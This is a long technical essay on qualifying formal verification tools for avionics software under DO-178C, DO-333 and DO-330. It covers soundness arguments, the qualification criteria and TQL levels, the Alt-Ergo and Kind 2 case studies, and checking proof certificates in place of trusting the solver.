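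In abstract interpretation, the rule for each operation must allow for everything the operation can do. A rule can fail to account for overflow, or for two names that refer to the same memory. Suppose a program sets *x* to 5, writes 0 to the location that a pointer *p* refers to, and then divides by *x*. If *p* can point to *x*, the program may divide by zero. An analysis that assumes *p* points elsewhere will record *x* as 5 and report that the division is safe. That assumption might be reasonable for a program whose coding rules forbid such pointers, but the team would have to state it and show that the code follows those rules.

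### What an applicant can offer as evidence

In 2011, Joyce worried that experts might know which methods were sound without knowing what objective evidence to give a certification authority. He also asked how precisely an applicant should have to identify a theorem-proving approach, since the label "theorem proving" covers many logics and techniques.

Cofer, who served on the subgroup that wrote the supplement, said in 2015 that the typical evidence that a method is sound is peer-reviewed academic papers. Specialists can check a published soundness proof for mistakes, and later applicants can cite it instead of reconstructing it.

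However, a soundness proof holds only under the conditions the paper assumes. A paper on interval analysis might assume integers of unlimited size, as the first version of the averaging example did. Its theorem could be correct and still not apply to a program with 16-bit arithmetic. The applicant therefore needs to check that the paper's conditions hold for the language, the computer and the way the team uses the method.

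The organisers of the Schloss Dagstuhl seminar thought it unrealistic to expect avionics developers to construct a soundness argument without help from experts. They observed that most practising engineers don't understand soundness well and that the relevant knowledge isn't collected in one place.

Tool vendors have started to supply some of that help. MathWorks' *Qualified Model Verification* (2017) describes a kit for its Simulink Design Verifier, which looks for errors in software designs. The kit contains evidence that the formal method is sound and material for qualifying the tool. A vendor knows its algorithm better than an applicant does, but it has a commercial interest in the conclusion and can't check the assumptions behind a particular customer's analysis.

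### Why the condition covers the method and not the tool

Cofer stresses that DO-333's soundness requirement applies to the underlying method rather than the tool. For any tool that supports the analysis, the supplement refers to the separate guidance on tool qualification.

For example, the interval method calculates the highest possible sum as *a*₂ + *b*₂. If a programmer mistakenly types *a*₂ + *b*₁, the tool will calculate that two readings between 0 and 20,000 add up to at most 20,000, and report that the sum can't overflow. The method is still sound and the paper that justifies it is still correct, but the tool's answer is false. Only tool qualification, or some other check on the output, could catch the mistake.

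Cofer explains that the committee left the soundness of tools to qualification so as not to "raise the bar". Ordinary verification tools can also miss errors, and authorities don't ask for a mathematical proof of their correctness. A stricter rule for formal tools could push teams back towards less thorough methods. The Dagstuhl organisers also warned that unnecessarily expensive qualification could do more harm than good. Treating the method and the tool separately also suits the evidence, because a theorem about interval arithmetic applies to every tool that uses it, while evidence about a tool applies to one version in one intended use.

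One argument against the division is that it allows weaker evidence for the tool, which is more likely to fail than the method. Soundness is a claim that the tool never gives a false "proved". Qualification of most verification tools relies on test cases that show the tool meets its user's requirements, but no finite set of tests can establish that it never gives a false result. The tool can also be much more complicated than the method it implements. Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, notes that modern model checkers are complex programs that call SMT solvers, which are also complex, to decide whether sets of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. A short published proof about the algorithm is little evidence that this code is free of errors.

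Sometimes the method is hard to separate from the tool. The computer scientist Regehr describes an analyser he wrote to calculate how much stack memory a program for a small microcontroller could need. He took his model of the processor from its documentation and wrote both the model and the property directly into the analyser's C++ code. He also stated the property in English in a paper, but never in mathematics. An applicant who used such a tool would have to extract a precise description of the method from the code before anyone could judge whether the method was sound.

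In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai object to safety arguments that cite only a tool's final verdict. They argue that reviewers then can't properly judge whether the tool's output is trustworthy or whether it supports the claim at hand, which they treat as separate questions.

Another way to justify a verdict is to show the reasoning behind it. Researchers used a tool called AutoCert to check the claim that an unmanned aircraft's autopilot software correctly calculated a control value for the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, during descent. AutoCert derives logical statements about source code and passes the resulting verification conditions to theorem provers. A second tool turned its output into a structured argument that linked the written claim to its formal version, the assumptions and the individual proofs.

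A reviewer can use such an argument to find the axioms and decide how closely to examine them. Denney and Pai describe three levels of scrutiny: assuming an axiom is valid, inspecting it, and testing it against an executable model. A test at −32,768 would expose the false axiom about absolute values. The argument is less effective at revealing faults in the tool that generates it. If AutoCert left out a necessary verification condition, the overall claim could be false even though every proof in the argument was correct.

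## Deciding whether the tool must be qualified, and qualifying it

A soundness argument covers a method but not the program that implements it, so the team still has to decide what to do about the program. Suppose an engineer runs a model checker to find mistakes early, then carries out every review and test that DO-178C calls for. The model checker doesn't need qualification, because those reviews and tests don't rely on its results. Qualification becomes an issue when the team wants to use the tool's verdict as evidence.

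### When a tool needs qualification

Cofer tells tool developers that a team must qualify a tool if three conditions hold: the team is using the tool to satisfy a certification objective; the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process; and no one verifies the tool's output.

For a formal tool, the last answer can depend on the verdict. If a model checker returns "false" for the rule that exactly one mode is active, an engineer can verify the output by replaying the counterexample. A "proved" verdict alone gives the engineer nothing to replay, so verifying it would mean reviewing every mode transition by hand, which is the work the team hoped to avoid.

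According to Pothon's *Dissimilar tools*, a team can verify an unqualified tool's output with a combination of reviews, analyses and automated checks by other tools, as long as together they satisfy every objective that applies to that output. Cofer gives the example of a code generator, which turns a model into source code. Qualifying the generator is expensive because it could insert an error into the airborne software. The team can instead qualify a separate program that compares the generated code with the model. This program needs much less evidence because it can miss an error but can't insert one.

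An appendix to DO-330 discusses this arrangement. As Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, summarises it, the team has to consider four things:

- whether the qualified tool covers all the objectives for the other tool's output
- whether the team has configured and set it up correctly
- whether a single error could affect both tools, for instance through a shared library
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the qualified one

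It is less clear whether two unqualified model checkers need qualification when they check each other. Suppose the team gives both the same model and property, and accepts "proved" only if they agree. In *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, a talk he described as preliminary work, Lawford found that on a literal reading of DO-330 neither tool needs qualification. Cofer asks whether either tool needs it and answers "Probably".

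Lawford's own example shows why agreement between provers can mislead. The Tabular Expression Toolbox checks that a table of requirements covers every input and that its cases don't overlap. It runs each check in two separate provers, PVS and CVC3, but generates the input for both from one internal copy of the table. If that copy is wrong, both provers can give a result that is correct for the copy but not for the original table. Lawford concludes that the team has to qualify the toolbox but not the provers.

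### The three criteria and the qualification levels

A tool's qualification level depends on the software level and on how the team uses the tool. DO-178B divided tools into development tools and verification tools. DO-178C replaced these with three criteria, which split the old verification tools into two groups:

- **Criterion 1** covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error.
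- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that automates a verification process and could fail to detect an error, if the team also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing something else. That can be another verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
- **Criterion 3** covers a tool that could fail to detect an error, if criterion 2 doesn't apply.

Cofer reproduces the resulting levels:

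| How the team uses the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It verifies, and its result also justifies dropping something else (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only verifies (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Level E software has no objectives, so there is no credit to claim. A tool that only analyses software falls under criterion 2 or 3, and the choice between them matters only at Levels A and B.

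Criterion 2 exists because DO-178C relies on overlapping checks. AdaCore describes verification as a series of filters that examine the same material in different ways, so one may catch what another misses. Under criterion 2, the applicant argues that the tool's check is thorough enough to make another filter unnecessary. Pothon explains that the qualification level is higher because that filter is lost.

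### Two tools at Level A

Suppose a team uses a model checker to verify the mode logic of a Level A flight guidance system. The team claims credit for the objectives that the tool addresses directly, which are that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirements and are accurate and consistent. It still reviews the source code and tests the executable object code against both sets of requirements. If the model checker misses a fault that leaves two modes active, a later test may find it. The tool meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5.

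An analyser might prove that a Level A program never divides by zero, and the team might use this result in place of part of its source code review. If the team uses the result for nothing else, the analyser also meets criterion 3. But the project's design rules might require a guard before each division, which substitutes a safe value if the divisor is zero. If the team stops writing these guards because of the proof, it has used the analyser's result to eliminate a development activity that affects the airborne software. No guard will then prevent the fault if the result is wrong, so the analyser meets criterion 2 and needs TQL-4.

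The analyser is the same program in both versions of the example, and the team may even have run it only once. As Pothon points out, these two criteria differ only in the credit claimed. So a vendor can't say which qualification level a tool needs without knowing which activities the customer plans to omit by using it.

An applicant who lacks the data for TQL-4 can qualify the analyser at TQL-5 and keep the guards. If the tool is a commercial product, DO-330 also allows the applicant to add to the supplier's data to meet TQL-4.

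Another route is to qualify the tool at TQL-5, keep all the other checks and record what they find. If one of those checks never finds an error after the tool has run, the team can propose dropping it, and use the service history to support TQL-4. Pothon considers this more promising for tools than for airborne software, where claiming credit for service history remains very difficult. However, a clean record may be weak evidence of the tool's reliability if the software contained few errors of the relevant kind.

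### Where criterion 2 begins when proof replaces unit tests

Dropping the guards clearly falls under criterion 2. Replacing unit tests with proofs is harder to classify, and is also the saving that makes formal analysis most attractive.

Lawford's own example of criterion 2 is a team that proves that code conforms to its low-level requirements, then says that it doesn't need unit tests. On this view, the proof verifies the source code, and the unit tests are a separate verification process that the team has eliminated.

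An applicant could argue the opposite from DO-333, which accepts formal analysis as a way of meeting the objectives for executable object code. The proof would then be the required verification process, performed by a different technique. The tool automates that process and could fail to detect an error, so only criterion 3 would apply. Moy and Ledinot similarly describe Airbus's unit proof as a technique that achieves the low-level requirements objectives in place of unit testing, though they don't discuss qualification levels.

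In Pothon's account, criterion 3 applies when the credit concerns only the item that the tool produces or verifies, and criterion 2 applies when it extends to objectives beyond the data that the tool directly verifies. A unit proof tool reads source code, so claiming credit for executable object code goes beyond what the tool examined, which suggests criterion 2. A stack analyser that reads the compiled program examines the object code directly, so criterion 3 fits.

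Lawford's reading seems the better one at Levels A and B, since criterion 2 is meant for cases where another check has been removed. The applicant might reply that the prover gets credit only for the source code, because the evidence for property preservation carries the result from source code to object code. But that evidence concerns the compiler, so it wouldn't expose an error in the prover. If the prover wrongly reports that a function limits the rudder command, the compiler faithfully translates the faulty function, and the team has no unit test left that would expose the fault. Integration tests may not find it either.

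Under DO-330, an applicant may be able to negotiate a lower qualification level. The decision depends on how significant the credit is and how likely it is that other activities would have detected the same errors. The applicant has to put the proposed level in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and coordinate closely with the authority. Pothon, writing soon after DO-330 was published, wasn't sure that this guidance would be easier to apply than the note it replaced.

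DO-178B had no equivalent of criterion 2, so a tool's earlier approval doesn't settle whether it meets the current rules. Pothon warns that a verification tool qualified under DO-178B will need additional work if it now falls under that criterion.

### What goes into a TQL-5 package

Lawford counts 14 objectives at TQL-5, using figures from Nick Tudor of the company D-RisQ. Six concern the tool's operational requirements and installation, four concern liaison with the certification authority, two concern quality assurance and two concern configuration management. The user can meet all of them without development data from the company or university that wrote the tool.

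The work starts in the certification plan, where the applicant states why the tool needs qualification, at what level and for which credit. FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a TQL-5 tool doesn't need a separate qualification plan. Without one, the certification plan must include at least the following:

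- an overview of the tool's functions and interfaces
- the qualification data the team will produce
- anything that may affect qualification, such as reuse, service history or the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic
- who is responsible for what

Determinism needs some thought for a tool such as Kind 2, a model checker that runs several proof engines at once, because the engine that finishes first may differ from one run to the next.

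The **tool operational requirements** state what the user needs the tool to do. For the mode-logic model checker, they would identify the modelling language and the features the team uses, the form of the properties, the possible verdicts and the computer the tool runs on. The central requirement might be that whenever the tool reports "proved", the property holds in every state the model can reach. The requirements don't have to cover functions the team won't use.

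**Tests against the requirements.** The team writes test cases with known answers and checks that the tool returns them. One test model could be a counter that starts at 0, increases by 1 at each step and stops at 10. The tool should report "proved" for the property that the counter never exceeds 10. For the property that it never exceeds 9, the tool should report "false" and return a ten-step counterexample. A faulty tool that stopped searching after nine steps would pass the first test and fail the second.

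**Validation.** A tool can comply with its requirements and still be unsuitable for the project. Suppose an overflow analyser is required to treat integers as having no size limit. It may pass every test of that requirement but be useless for a program with 16-bit integers. DO-330 therefore has two validation objectives. The team reviews the requirements to check that they are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and it runs the tool to check that it meets the needs of the software project.

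**Installation.** The team installs the tool in the environment where engineers will use it, and runs the user's verification and validation there. If the workstation changes, the user can assess the effect without involving the tool's developer. The user may only need to show that the developer's test environment still represents the new one, and to reconsider the user's own checks.

**Configuration records.** The team identifies and archives the tool and its qualification data, so that anyone can tell which version produced each result. A new project can reuse the data unchanged only if the tool version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the required qualification level is no higher. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker of that name, calls the conflict between this discipline and rapid development "acute". Each release that changes the tool's capabilities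 may require another qualification.

At every qualification level, the team has to analyse how the tool's known problems affect the operational requirements. If the developer has reported that a model checker mishandles arrays with more than 65,535 elements, the team can show that its model has no arrays that large, or claim no credit for models that do. Pothon acknowledges that this analysis is difficult without information from the vendor. The committee included it because a known limitation might reduce the credit that the tool can support.

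Vendors do much of this work in advance. AbsInt's safety manuals for Astrée and its timing and stack analysers list the data DO-330 requires and explain how the company's support kits provide them. In a presentation on the company's approach, Kaestner and Ferdinand start with a soundness proof of the mathematical specification and then generate the analyser automatically from it. They then use the support kits to show that the implementation works correctly in the customer's own setting. Together, the proof and the kits give the customer more reason for confidence than tests alone, and more than TQL-5 requires.

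### What TQL-4 adds

TQL-4 has the same 14 objectives and 24 more. Most of the additions are there because the developer must derive a second set of requirements, called tool requirements, from the operational requirements. The tool requirements must describe everything the tool does, including functions the user didn't ask for. The developer must then explain why those extra functions can't affect the results the user needs.

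For the division analyser, an operational requirement might be to report every division whose divisor could be zero. The tool requirements would specify how the tool calculates a range for each operation, what it does at a loop and what it reports when it runs out of memory. Under DO-330, tool requirements should identify ways the tool can fail and define its response, so that a failure doesn't produce a wrong answer. An analyser that ran out of memory halfway through a program should report "unknown" or stop with an error, rather than report that it found no problems.

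TQL-4 also requires more detail about the tool's architecture and evidence that the tool complies with the tool requirements. The operational requirements may be checked more closely too. DO-330 has an objective that they be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent, which Lawford's list for TQL-5 omits. FAS has published a clarification of this objective.

Cofer says that a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must meet essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself. That seems too strong for TQL-4, which has 38 objectives, compared with 71 for Level A software. The bigger difficulty is obtaining the qualification data. A university group may have developed a model checker for fifteen years without ever writing requirements for it, and a customer can't easily reconstruct them.

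### What a TQL-5 package leaves unknown about the tool

A TQL-5 package shows that the tool gave the expected answers in the cases the team tried. It needn't include a description of the algorithm as implemented, a review of the tool's source code or a measurement of how much of that code the tests exercised. A tool with a serious fault in code that the tests never reached could therefore qualify at the same level as a careful implementation of a published method.

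Tinelli lists what someone must trust to accept a model checker's result. The logic must be sound, and the model must describe the real system. The tool must translate the model correctly into its internal form, use sound algorithms and implement them correctly. Any outside libraries and solvers must also be correct, as must the compiler that built the tool, the machine that runs it, and the code that reads the input and prints the answer. A test of the complete tool exercises many of these at once, but only on the input tested.

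DO-330 has objectives for outside software, which it calls external components, such as routines for managing files and allocating memory. According to Pothon, however, only TQL-1 and TQL-2 require a check that the developer has correctly identified these components and their interfaces, and only TQL-1 requires an analysis of whether tests exercise each of their functions. An SMT solver inside a model checker seems to count as an external component, so a team could qualify the model checker at TQL-4 or TQL-5 without examining the solver separately.

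### Qualifying Alt-Ergo for the Airbus A350

Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver developed by French researchers, illustrates what qualification involves when a team examines the tool's internals. Airbus wanted to use it on the A350 with Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. Frama-C produces logical formulas about the code, and Alt-Ergo tries to prove them.

The tool was an unusually good candidate for qualification. According to Tinelli, it had about 10,000 lines of OCaml, a programming language whose style let the developers keep the code close to the method's formal description. They had also proved the core of the method correct in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

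The package covered five parts of version 0.94 of the solver, which handled propositional logic, equality, types, quantifiers such as "for all", and arithmetic on integers and real numbers. The French research institute Inria wrote a rigorous 65-page description of these parts, using text and inference rules. An inference rule defines what the solver may conclude from given facts, for example that *a* = *c* follows from *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*. Each section gave precise requirements for the tool.

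The developers then made a version of Alt-Ergo that produced traces for those requirements, and wrote about 600 tests to check correctness and coverage. They disabled every feature outside the package. Alt-Ergo's components for arrays and for bit vectors, which represent numbers as a computer stores them, are not listed among the qualified parts. Disabling a component can leave more formulas unproved, but it prevents an untested component from producing a false proof.

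The process took two to three person-months. Tinelli calls it "non-trivial", mainly because the developers had to identify a set of rules and requirements that covered the entire tool, and they would have to repeat the work for later versions. They also benefited from the process because they reviewed all the code and sometimes improved it.

Three months of work is little for an airliner programme, but Tinelli considers traditional qualification infeasible for the major SMT solvers, which have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimised C or C++. Scaling Alt-Ergo's figures in proportion to code size would give 20 to 75 person-months and 6,000 to 15,000 tests. A large manufacturer could manage that once. But optimised code is harder to match with a list of inference rules, so the actual effort is probably greater, and the manufacturer would have to repeat some of it for each new version.

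These estimates apply to a package that describes the solver's internal reasoning. A TQL-5 package based only on the user's requirements would be much cheaper, even for a large solver, but would reveal much less about the solver. The Alt-Ergo package also didn't cover Frama-C. If Frama-C produced the wrong formula, Alt-Ergo could prove it correctly and the conclusion about the C code would still be false.

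### Simulated packages for Kind 2, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk

Rockwell Collins led a counterpart to Kestrel Technology's study for NASA. Both teams simulated qualification by producing the documents without asking an authority to approve them for an aircraft. NASA published the results to help both applicants and certification authorities.

Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa worked on Kind 2. It checks models written in an extension of Lustre, a language for systems that repeatedly read inputs and compute outputs, such as flight controls. Kind 2 was a much harder subject for qualification than Alt-Ergo because it runs several engines concurrently, simplifies the model in several stages and calls two large SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* also reports on a second approach, in which the team would qualify a separate program that checks Kind 2's proofs.

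Kestrel's team worked on Java PathFinder, which NASA describes as a model checking tool, and CodeHawk, which it describes as an abstract interpretation engine for static analysis tools. An engine is harder to qualify because operational requirements describe what a user needs, and these can't be complete enough to test until someone decides what analyser to build on the engine and for what certification credit.

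In 2015, members of the Kind 2 team described obstacles to qualifying formal tools. Tinelli pointed to the cost of taking such complex tools through the traditional process. Cofer saw a mismatch between the evidence that qualification requires and the "right way" to establish confidence in a formal tool. Researchers tend to offer a proof about the algorithm, while an authority expects operational requirements, test results and configuration records. Cofer advised developers to keep research on assurance separate from the documents needed for qualification.

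Engineers also tend to use tools in chains. A project might use one tool to translate a model, another to generate formulas and a third to prove them. Each could pass its own tests while two of them disagreed about, for example, whether dividing −7 by 2 gives −3 or −4. The organisers of the Schloss Dagstuhl seminar noted that different organisations usually produce the tools in a chain, and that joining them takes significant effort. Bush and colleagues investigated ways to reduce the risks of these chains in the third part of the Kestrel study.

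The seminar's participants were more encouraging about single tools. They told academic developers that qualification can be much easier than meeting the standard of proof they might set themselves. The simulated packages support this to some extent, because they give developers examples to follow. But they don't show whether an authority would have accepted them, or how much credit it would have granted.

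### Bugs in mature solvers, and whether the tests would find them

Tinelli told his audience in 2015 that "Bugs are still discovered in mature solvers". The remark shows that years of use by specialists hadn't removed every fault, but it can't support an error rate because he gave no count and didn't separate crashes from false proofs. He added that even proof assistants such as Coq and Isabelle, which researchers value for their reliability, lose some assurance when they accept answers from these solvers.

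Qualification tests will probably find a fault that affects ordinary uses of the tool, but they are less likely to find one that appears only with an unusual combination of features. Faults of the second kind are the ones likely to remain in a mature solver, because users have already run into the common ones.

Testing can miss rare solver bugs. Suppose a bug makes a solver accept one in 1,000 of the false formulas that a project might give it. If a team tests the solver on 600 false formulas chosen at random, the chance that all the tests miss the bug is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. The chance is about 0.2% for a bug that affects one false formula in 100, and about 94% for one that affects one in 10,000.

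Engineers choose real test cases to exercise particular requirements, so these tests should catch more faults in a single rule than random ones would, but possibly fewer faults that arise when several rules interact. A solver can't give a false "proved" for a true formula, so tests with true formulas can't directly expose this kind of error. If half of the 600 formulas were true, the chance of missing the one-in-1,000 bug would rise to about 74%.

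The danger to an aircraft is smaller than these percentages suggest. A solver bug can hide a fault only if the airborne software has one, the resulting false formula triggers the bug, and every remaining review and test misses the problem. At criterion 3, most of those reviews and tests are still in place. If the team has used the proof to drop its unit tests, fewer remain, and the same bug is more serious.

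A qualified tool also only has to be as dependable as the process it replaces, and human reviewers get tired and miss errors. Pothon reports that the committee wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. A solver that is wrong about one false formula in 1,000 might easily be more reliable than a person reading the code. But a reviewer's mistake usually affects one review, while a solver repeats its mistake wherever the same pattern appears, on every project that uses that version.

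When someone finds such a bug after qualification, the team has to establish whether it affects proofs they have already used. They can identify the version from the configuration records and use the known-problem analysis to check whether the project uses the affected feature. If it does, they may have to rerun the proofs with a corrected solver, which is a new version and needs its own qualification.

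## Checking each proof instead of trusting the tool that found it

Qualifying a large solver is expensive, and the team has to repeat some of the work for each new version. An alternative is to have the solver write out a proof, called a proof certificate, whenever it reports "proved", and to have a separate, much smaller program check it. If the checker correctly accepts the certificate, the result holds even if the solver has faults. The team can then qualify the checker instead of the solver.

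A certificate does for "proved" what a replayable counterexample already does for "false".

### Proving the tool correct or checking each result

Another option is to prove the model checker itself correct, which would show that whenever it reports "proved", the property holds, whatever the system and property. A certificate shows only that one particular property holds for one particular system.

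*Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* (Mebsout and Tinelli, 2016) compares proving a tool correct with checking a certificate for each result. A tool that has been proved correct needs no extra checking after each run, and researchers have built one for systems with finitely many states. But the proof usually takes enormous effort, and any change to the tool means redoing some of it. Tinelli expects that Kind 2, the model checker from the NASA study, would be hard to prove correct for much the same reasons it is hard to qualify. Adding certificates to Kind 2 took much less work, but every result then requires generating and checking a certificate.

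Certificates also guard against some failures that a proof about the tool's source code would not cover. If a compiler error or a memory fault corrupts a run of the model checker, the certificate will either fail the check or still be a valid proof.

### A certificate for a small counter

A Kind 2 certificate is a pair (*k*, φ), where *k* is a whole number and φ is a statement about the system's state. A two-line counter shows what they do:

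- *n* starts at 0.
- At each step, *n* becomes 0 if it was 5, and *n* + 1 otherwise.

The counter runs from 0 to 5 and starts again. Suppose the property to prove is that *n* is never 7.

Ordinary induction requires showing that the property holds at the start, and that if it holds in one state, it also holds in the next. The property holds at the start because 0 is not 7. But the second step fails because the property holds at 6 and not at the next state, 7. The real counter never reaches 6, but the induction argument doesn't exclude that state.

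*k*-induction assumes that the property holds in *k* consecutive states, not just one. For *k* = 2, the first two states are 0 and 1, and neither is 7. If two consecutive states are not 7 but the next one is, the second must be 6 and the first must be 5. But 5 is followed by 0, so no such sequence exists. The property is therefore 2-inductive, and the certificate is (2, *n* ≠ 7).

A stronger statement can make a larger *k* unnecessary. The statement *n* ≤ 5 is true at the start, and if it is true in one state, it is true in the next. It also implies that *n* is not 7, so (1, *n* ≤ 5) is another valid certificate. Without a stronger statement, proving that *n* is never 100 would require *k* = 95, because the unreachable states from 6 to 99 form a sequence of 94. The certificate (1, *n* ≤ 5) works for that property too.

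In general, a certificate for a property P is valid if three checks succeed. Here T(*s*, *t*) means that the system can move from state *s* to state *t*.

1. **Base case:** φ holds in the first *k* states of every run.
2. **Step case:** if φ holds in *k* consecutive states, it holds in the next one. In symbols, φ(*s*₀) ∧ … ∧ φ(*s*ₖ₋₁) ∧ T(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ T(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) implies φ(*s*ₖ).
3. **Implication:** φ(*s*) implies P(*s*) for every state *s*.

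### How Kind 2 turns the pair into a proof

Kind 2 first translates the Lustre model into logical formulas for the initial states, the transitions and the property. Several engines then search for a proof in parallel. One uses *k*-induction and produces a certificate of the form (*k*, P). Another uses the IC3 algorithm, which adds conditions to P until the combination is 1-inductive. Other engines look for facts that might help, each with its own certificate. Kind 2 combines the certificates by joining their statements with "and" and taking the largest *k*.

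The combined certificate often contains more than the proof needs, so Kind 2 tries smaller values of *k* and then removes unnecessary statements. In Mebsout and Tinelli's tests, this removed 236 of the 243 statements in one certificate and reduced *k* from 36 to 2 in another case. A smaller *k* makes the certificate easier to check because the work of checking the base case grows with the square of *k*.

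Kind 2 then passes the three checks to the SMT solver CVC4. CVC4 produces a proof for each check, because with only a "yes" result the team would have to trust one large program in place of another. Kind 2 combines the three proofs into one, written in a language called LFSC.

The LFSC checker reads a set of proof rules along with a proof, and confirms that each step of the proof follows from a rule. Under the rule for *k*-induction, the checker computes the base and step formulas itself from the system, φ and *k*, so it won't accept a result if Kind 2 has proved easier formulas instead.

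In 2015, Tinelli gave the checker's size as 3,500 lines of C++. The 2016 paper gives 5,300 lines, plus 444 lines of proof rules. Even the larger figure is a small fraction of the size of a major SMT solver.

### Steps that the checker accepts without proof

In 2016, CVC4 couldn't yet record all of its reasoning in the certificates, so it filled the gaps with a rule called trust_f, which lets a proof derive any formula.

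The slides for Mebsout and Tinelli's 2016 talk on the paper show the complete proof for a tiny program that detects when its input changes from false to true. Each of the three checks uses trust_f to derive "false" and then "not false", which contradict each other. CVC4 had presumably settled these easy formulas during simplification, which its proofs didn't cover. The property is true, but the same steps would "prove" any other property.

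CVC4's successor, cvc5, does much better. Tinelli's *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT* (2024) reports that it produces detailed proofs in the great majority of cases, with little extra running time. But Kind 2's documentation page *Proof Certificates* says that its proofs still contain trust steps, or holes, by default. An option makes these holes smaller, though probably more numerous, and makes the proofs orders of magnitude larger and slower to check.

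A team seeking credit would therefore need to list every trust step in a proof and justify each one separately. The checker's tool operational requirements should specify this, because a message that the proof is valid isn't enough.

Another gap arises when a model checker simplifies the model before searching, because the invariant it finds may hold only for the simplified version. Sindoni, Pasini and colleagues address this in *A Theorem Prover Based Approach for SAT-Based Model Checking Certification* (2025) by combining the two approaches to trust. They use the theorem prover PVS to prove once that certain simplifications are legitimate, and then to check, for each result, that the conditions for using the simplification hold.

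One such simplification treats a system's start-up steps separately. PVS has to check that the property holds during start-up, that start-up ends in the states the rest of the proof assumes, and that the property holds from then on. PVS completed 166 of 189 runs, each within an hour. It was much slower than the model checkers, mainly because of type-checking and internal bookkeeping. It also relies on the SMT solver Yices for the final logical steps, so Yices must still be trusted.

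### Checking the translation with a second front end

The proof is about the formulas that Kind 2 generated from the Lustre model, so if the translation is wrong, the proof may be correct but apply to a different system. Kind 2 checks for this by comparing its translation with that of JKind, a Lustre model checker from Rockwell Collins. Separate teams developed the two programs, JKind in Java and Kind 2 in OCaml.

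Kind 2 combines the two translations into one system that gives them the same inputs. It then tries to prove that the property has the same truth value in both translations at every step. Because this is an invariant, Kind 2 can prove it by *k*-induction and produce a second certificate for the LFSC checker. To make the proof easier, Kind 2 also tries to prove that matching variables in the two translations are always equal, and uses whichever equalities it proves.

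Comparing only the property allows the two translations to differ in harmless ways. Suppose JKind translates the counter correctly, but Kind 2 makes it reset after 6 instead of 5. Neither version reaches 7, so the comparison succeeds, and the conclusion about the original counter is still right. If Kind 2 made the counter reset after 4 and JKind made it reset after 8, the comparison would fail when JKind's version reached 7.

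The comparison can't detect an error that both translations share. If the Lustre model resets after 8 and both programs translate the 8 as 5, the checker will accept a proof that *n* is never 7, although the real counter reaches 7 on every cycle. Mebsout and Tinelli therefore describe the result as evidence that the translation is trustworthy, not a guarantee.

### What a user still has to trust

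For an ordinary model checker, Tinelli's list of what someone must trust has nine items: the logic, the model and properties, the translation, the algorithms, their implementation, outside components, the compiler, the computer, and the code that handles input and output. With certificates, he reduces the list to five:

1. The logic is sound.
2. The model and properties accurately describe the real system.
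3. The certificate is sufficient to show that the properties hold for that system.
4. The checker is sound, and its implementation, compilation and execution are correct.
5. The checker reads its input and reports its answer correctly.

The gain is more than a drop from nine items to five, because the last two now concern only a few thousand lines of code. The third still covers the translation, so it includes the assumption that Kind 2 and JKind don't share an error. The first two are unchanged.

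### What checking costs

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the method on academic and industrial models whose properties Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. They generated and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of these, and a complete proof, including the translation, for 60%. Most of the failures came from limits on the proofs CVC4 could produce. The whole process generally took less than ten times as long as proving the property alone.

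Larger models can be more troublesome. Tinelli's preliminary results from 2015 include three for which checking the certificate took between two and a half and just over three times as long as finding the proof:

| Model | Finding the proof | Generating the certificate | Checking the certificate | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBS | 806 s | 866 s | 2,036 s | 26 |
| Leader_Selection | 1,247 s | 1,026 s | 4,049 s | 41 |
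| Pilot_Flying | 3,342 s | 5,581 s | 10,628 s | 52 |

These times are for checking the (*k*, φ) pair with the SMT solver Z3, so they don't include producing or checking an LFSC proof. The five-minute limit in the 2016 tests would probably have excluded all three models.

The large values of *k* probably explain much of the time taken. A smaller pilot-flying model with *k* = 1 took 14 seconds to prove, and its certificate took only 0.2 seconds to check. Comparing the translations can also be slow. For a model of a microwave oven controller, Kind 2 proved the original property in under 3 seconds but needed 36 seconds to prove the translations equivalent.

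Three hours of computer time is worth spending on an aircraft project if it saves weeks of testing or qualification work. A missing proof is a bigger problem because if CVC4 can't produce a certificate for a property, the team has to qualify Kind 2 after all or verify that property another way.

### Qualifying the checker

The proof checker's qualification level depends on the certification credit the team claims, as the model checker's would. TQL-5 is enough if the team keeps its other reviews and tests, but the proof checker probably needs TQL-4 if the team uses the proofs to replace unit tests at Level A or B.

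TQL-4 requires development data, which is much easier to produce for a small program. The LFSC checker has about half as many lines as Alt-Ergo, whose qualification took two to three person-months. However, FAS notes that at TQL-1 through TQL-4, the tools used to develop or verify a tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. Mebsout and Tinelli planned to prove the LFSC rules correct in a proof assistant such as Coq or Isabelle. A team that wanted TQL-4 credit for such a proof might also have to qualify the proof assistant.

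The 444 lines of rules need as much care as the checker's code. They are part of the method, so DO-333's soundness requirement applies to them. A single unsound rule could make even a correct checker accept a false proof. An expert could realistically review a rule set of this size.

A qualified checker could also stay the same while the model checker changes, which would avoid much of the repeated work, but only if the proof format is stable. Kind 2 uses different rule files with cvc5 than it did with CVC4, so a team that had qualified the old files would have had to assess the new ones.

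### Checking generated code, and comparing two tools

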